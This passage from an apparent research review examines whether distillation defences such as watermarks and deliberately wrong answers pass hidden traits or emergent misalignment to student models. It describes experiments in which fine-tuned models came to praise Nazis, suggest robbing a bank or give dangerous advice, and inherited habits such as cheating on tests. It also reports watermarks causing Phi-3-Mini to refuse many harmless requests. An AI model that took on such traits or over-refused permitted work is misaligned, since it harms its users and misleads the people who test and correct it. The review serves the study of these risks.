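LoRA rank affects watermarks and hidden traits differently. In the TextSeal experiments described earlier, a higher rank made the watermark much easier to detect. A watermark consists of thousands of small biases in token choice, one for each run of preceding tokens, and a student needs capacity to store them. A preference for cats seems to need only one or two directions in the student's weights. Lowering the rank to keep a student from learning a watermark could therefore make some hidden traits stronger.

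The same difference between deliberate and accidental signals appears when the teacher only grades a student's work. *Radioactive Feedback* found that a deliberate bias in an OpenAI model's scores reached students from other model families. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's hidden preference can reach a student through scores alone, even though the student trains only on its own writing, but it detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student.

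### Rivals' models and a provider's own

If a company trains its own base model and fine-tunes it on Claude's answers, the model would probably inherit few of Claude's hidden traits through this channel. It would still pick up whatever is visible in the answers, such as style, opinions and ways of working. Scale is a reason for some caution, because the Llama student's few percent came from a million short lists and MiniMax collected many times that number of exchanges. But the experimental teacher was told to think about cats all the time, and a commercial model's unnoticed traits may be much weaker.

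This is also relevant to Anthropic's statement that students can gain dangerous skills from exchanges about other subjects. The letter-counting skill did not transfer to the Nemotron student. A rival's student with a different base is more likely to gain such skills through general improvement in coding and reasoning than through hidden transfer.

The risk is greater for a provider that distills its own models. It may fine-tune one version of a base model, use that version to generate training data, and then train a fresh copy of the same base on that data. This meets the theorem's condition almost exactly. If the first version had learned to cheat on tests, its successor could learn some of the same habit from data that contains no cheating. Developers sometimes give a smaller student weights derived from the teacher's, because this improves ordinary distillation. A small model trained separately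 from the start is less exposed. For distillation between two sizes of Pythia, Tang and colleagues found that 18% of students passed every control, with a median gain of 1.9 points.

Customers can also match the teacher and student exactly without knowing it. This happens when someone fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service on text that GPT-4.1 wrote, or when a developer trains Llama on the outputs of someone else's Llama-based product.

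Nobody has measured how often this happens in commercial training. Dubiński and colleagues say their results prove that complex traits can carry over, but don't establish how much this matters in practice. A provider can reduce the risk by testing the model that writes the data, where a bad trait should be strongest, and by testing the student with the system prompts it will have when deployed.

### Does rewriting the text remove the trait?

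Checking what outputs say cannot catch a trait that their content doesn't express. Gisler and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 nano a preference for one animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 unrelated sentences. One automated judge rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a second judge checked a sample of the rest. Students trained on paraphrases from the model that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The difference was 11 points for eagles and between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, while the difference for owls could have been due to chance.

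The researchers then had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as a claim that the animals look bloated. The students still came to prefer dolphins, by 18 points. Students trained on a neutral model's paraphrases of the same insults showed no clear change, so frequent mention of dolphins wasn't the cause.

In these experiments the model with the trait did the paraphrasing, so it chose every word. Paraphrasing by a different model should work better because it replaces many of those words. Draganov and colleagues found that this usually weakened the transfer of preferences through written answers but seldom stopped it. Their answers may also have contained clues in the meaning, which a faithful paraphrase keeps. Number lists have no meaning to keep, so scrambling them is a closer test. Shuffling the numbers across a teacher's replies sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1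 nano, Qwen and Gemma. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher began a reply with each number, Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the effect and OLMo students kept 5% to 36%. So in some models the trait is partly in how often the teacher uses each number, which shuffling doesn't change.

None of these studies tested the perturbations that providers use. A distortion-free watermark leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged on average, so there is little reason to expect it to remove a hidden trait. Antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's choices much more and could weaken an existing signal or add a new one. Summaries should have the largest effect if another model writes them. When Claude Haiku paraphrases what Claude Fable wrote between actions, the student trains on Haiku's wording, so any hidden trait it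 picks up from those passages is more likely to be Haiku's than Fable's.

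## Could subtly wrong answers make a student misbehave more widely?

A provider that puts errors into its answers expects a student trained on them to score lower on tests. Fine-tuning on bad answers in one subject can also make a model behave badly in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. The experiments that showed this did not study defences against distillation, but they are the closest evidence of how corrupted outputs might affect a student's behaviour.

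### Bad code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. According to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional misalignment*, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

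Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not misbehave more widely, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. So the faulty code alone didn't cause the problem. What the answers implied about the assistant that wrote them also mattered.

How often the model misbehaves depends on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterward because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship"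 after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

Both models have more than 200 billion parameters, and smaller models showed the effect inconsistently or not at all. This matters for distillation because the students in the antidistillation experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, while commercial distillers train much larger ones. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned. But their test questions are about harm and safety, which the medical advice directly concerns, so some of the misalignment may be what the models learned from the advice itself rather than a spread to other subjects.

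Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to a provider deliberately adding errors, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 prompts meant to reveal malicious or unethical behaviour.

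Every set of wrong answers made the model misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. Wrong mathematics answers had about as much effect as wrong answers in the other subjects, although mathematics has no obvious moral content. Most research on antidistillation alters mathematics solutions.

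### Why a narrow lesson spreads

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into features that people can often interpret. They compared the features before and after training on wrong answers. One feature, which normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, became much more active. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

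One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including unpleasant ones, when it is first trained on web text. Unpleasant speakers are more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice can lower the model's loss by making it imitate them more often. The model then also takes on their other habits.

A simplified calculation shows why the share of wrong answers matters. Suppose the model can answer either as a sound adviser, who is wrong 5% of the time, or as a reckless one, who is wrong 90% of the time. Each wrong answer in the data multiplies the odds on the reckless adviser by 90 ÷ 5 = 18. Each correct answer divides them by 95 ÷ 10 = 9.5. If half the answers are wrong, each pair of one wrong and one correct answer raises the odds by a factor of about 1.9, so the data eventually favor the reckless adviser. If a quarter are wrong, every four answers cut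 the odds by a factor of nearly 50. The odds rise overall only if more than about 44% of the answers are wrong. Fine-tuning doesn't follow this calculation exactly, and a model can also learn to be reckless about only one subject.

### How much wrong data it takes

Several groups have mixed good and bad training data to look for the threshold at which a model starts to misbehave more widely. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, with between 10% and 90% of each set correct. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two smaller models on three kinds of bad advice, with ordinary chat making up half of each set.

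| Study | Training data | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Mild, with 75% bad data |
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Appears with 25% bad data |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong finance, health or legal answers | Noticeable only above 75% bad data |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong code | None at any share |
| *Activation Oracles* | Half bad advice, half ordinary chat | Significant in one of six models, at 18% |

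The results in the paper by Ouyang and colleagues contradict its conclusion. The table uses the results, but in the conclusion they write that safety drops dramatically when only 10% of the data is wrong. Their results also differ from Wang's on health advice, for which both groups trained GPT-4o. Each group wrote its own data, and their tests differed too, so there is no single safe percentage.

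A low misalignment rate on a standard test can also be misleading. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave some when the questions mentioned the sea or fishing, including 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Its misalignment rate on the usual questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

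Those recipes resemble what a provider would produce by giving wrong answers only in a subject it wanted to protect. A student trained this way might pass general safety tests and misbehave mainly when asked about that subject.

Emergent misalignment is usually easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment rate to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. A similar amount of correct health advice brought it to 0.5%, so the corrective data doesn't have to cover the same subject as the data that caused the misalignment. Stopping training early can also help. When insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could usually avoid it by stopping after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task, but this never worked with medical advice.

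However, correction may not remove all of the misbehavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned an affected GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers, and its rate of misaligned answers to the usual questions fell almost to zero. With the code-like prompt the rate was 0.41%, while the original model gave no misaligned answers.

### What researchers have tested in students

No published study seems to have tested students trained on deliberately altered outputs for safety, honesty or calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The closest is *DistillGuard*, in which Jiang replaced up to 30% of a teacher's answers with wrong ones. Jiang told the teacher to solve each problem but arrive at the wrong answer. These wrong answers are worrying because they read like the teacher's normal work, much as Wang's subtly wrong advice did.

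Jiang tested the students only on mathematics, code and general chat. Their chat score, out of 10, fell steadily from 8.20 to 7.63 as the share of wrong answers rose to 30%. Jiang interprets this as damage to conversational behaviour. But the chat test includes mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, and a student trained on answers without reasoning scored 7.74. The decline is therefore weak evidence about the students' honesty. The experiment was also a weak test of wrong code. Asking for wrong answers to 30% of the coding problems lowered the teacher's pass rate by only about 1%, which suggests most of the supposedly wrong programs worked.

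Other defences have been tested even more narrowly. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), whose method corrupts the style of the teacher's answers, reports how altering different shares of them affects the student's mathematics scores. Hartman and colleagues likewise used reasoning benchmarks to test deleting important sentences. Accuracy scores can't replace tests of conduct, because distillation can change a model's truthfulness or ethics while hardly changing its accuracy, as *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes.

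A direct test would also have to separate the effect of the alteration from the effect of distillation itself. The medical student model in Jahan and Sun's experiment became less safe even though nobody had altered its teacher's text.

### Watermarks and the teacher's own conduct

A watermark can change the content of the teacher's answers, even though it isn't meant to add errors. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested a green-list watermark and Gumbel-max, the distortion-free method, on several open chat models. Both made the models' answers less truthful on a test of common misconceptions, and the green-list watermark had the larger effect.

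The effect on refusals varied by model. In Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2% with the green list and 43.5% with Gumbel-max. The model also gave fewer unsafe answers, but only because it had become more cautious about everything. In Qwen2-7B, refusals of harmless requests fell by 7.0% and 9.1%, respectively, and unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%.

The Gumbel-max results are surprising because the method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over keys. Verma and colleagues attribute the results to the loss of randomness in sampling. Chat formatting could reduce randomness further, because the same few marker tokens come just before every answer. A short-window watermark with a fixed key would therefore use the same random numbers to pick the first word each time. If those numbers happened to favour "Sorry", the model would refuse more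 often across all subjects, while a different key could make it refuse less often.

A student trained on the watermarked text would probably learn such a tilt the same way it learns other refusals, but no experiment seems to have checked this. The models in this study were small, most tests used a temperature of 1, and the harm was appreciable only at temperatures above 0.6.

The provider can largely undo the watermark's effect on the teacher's behaviour by generating two to four watermarked answers and returning the one that a separate model rates as most truthful, safe and helpful. This doesn't weaken the watermark, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

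### From altered answers to a public model

If a provider followed the US agencies' advice to alter its responses to suspected distillers, and did so by adding errors, those errors could reach the public in five steps:

1. The provider returns subtly wrong answers to an account it suspects.
2. The distiller fails to catch the errors and trains a student on them.
3. The student learns the errors, or becomes careless or malicious more generally.
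4. The developer's later training and testing leave the fault in place.
5. The developer releases the student, and people who had no part in the distillation use it.

The first step may not happen, because many alterations contain no falsehoods. PART reorders the reasoning, for example, and TARS deletes sentences from it. Emergent misalignment gives no reason to expect broad misbehaviour from either, but a student trained on reasoning without the teacher's doubts and self-checks could learn to sound more certain than it should. Antidistillation sampling does produce wrong answers, often along with obvious gibberish, and training on these may make the student incompetent without making it deceptive.

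Filtering can prevent the second step, at least in mathematics and code, where a distiller can check the answers. Medical and legal advice is much harder to check. A filter also catches the obvious errors first and leaves the subtle ones, which had a slightly stronger effect in Wang's experiments.

Dilution is another obstacle. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the 150,000 Claude exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek as a very small amount of data for training a language model. Suppose 30% of those answers had been wrong, the distiller had caught two-thirds of the errors, and the other 15,000 wrong answers had gone into a fine-tuning set of a million examples. Only 1.5% of the set would be wrong. But if all the errors concerned one subject and the set contained 30,000 examples on it, half of those examples would be wrong.

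The share of responses the provider alters also matters. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, student accuracy changed little until the provider altered more than half of its responses, and the drop became pronounced at 75%. If wrong answers work similarly, the provider would have to use them at rates that have caused wider misbehaviour in several experiments. A lower rate could be worse, because the student might still misbehave more widely without becoming much less capable. At 30%, Jiang's wrong answers barely affected the student's mathematics or code, while 25% was enough to cause some misalignment in Wang's health experiment. The models and tests differed, so these results don't establish that both effects would occur in the same student.

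The evidence on the third step is mixed. Companies train students large enough to be vulnerable, and the two open models that reliably became misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which the US agencies accuse of distillation. But the fine-tuning sets in those experiments consisted entirely of insecure code.

Some distillers use the teacher as a grader, so false grades could also make a student misbehave more widely. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and the model also became misaligned. A provider that returned false grades to a suspected distiller would be doing much the same thing. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment even when it only scores tokens the student has written.

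The strongest objection to the whole argument is probably that later training on a few hundred good examples reverses most emergent misalignment, and developers normally use far more than that before release. Ordinary factual errors may last longer, because training on correct health advice doesn't fix a wrong fact about tax. Any remaining misbehaviour would tend to appear only on prompts resembling the altered data, where general safety tests are least likely to find it.

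### Who would bear the harm

The student's mistakes could damage the reputation of the company that copied the outputs, but they would affect its users first. A patient might follow wrong advice about a medicine, or a programmer might accept insecure code, which would also put at risk everyone whose data the code handles. If the company publishes the weights, other developers will build on them without knowing what the student was trained on. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* points out that anyone trying to fix a distilled model may not have access to the teacher's original outputs.

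A business that the provider wrongly suspects could also fine-tune an internal model on the altered answers, with the provider's permission.

Supporters of these defences can reply that unaltered outputs also put people at risk. The Frontier Model Forum warns that copying a model's capabilities without its safety measures makes misuse more likely, and Just Security raises the possibility that openly released students could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An attacker can do less harm with a student that is worse at these tasks. But the errors only bring this benefit if they make the student less skilled in the dangerous subject, and emergent misalignment could make a student more willing to help with harm without reducing its skills.

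The developer that trains a model on the outputs and releases it is also responsible for testing it. But the secrecy that the agencies recommend would leave the developer unaware of the alterations, so it wouldn't know to look for any fault they caused.
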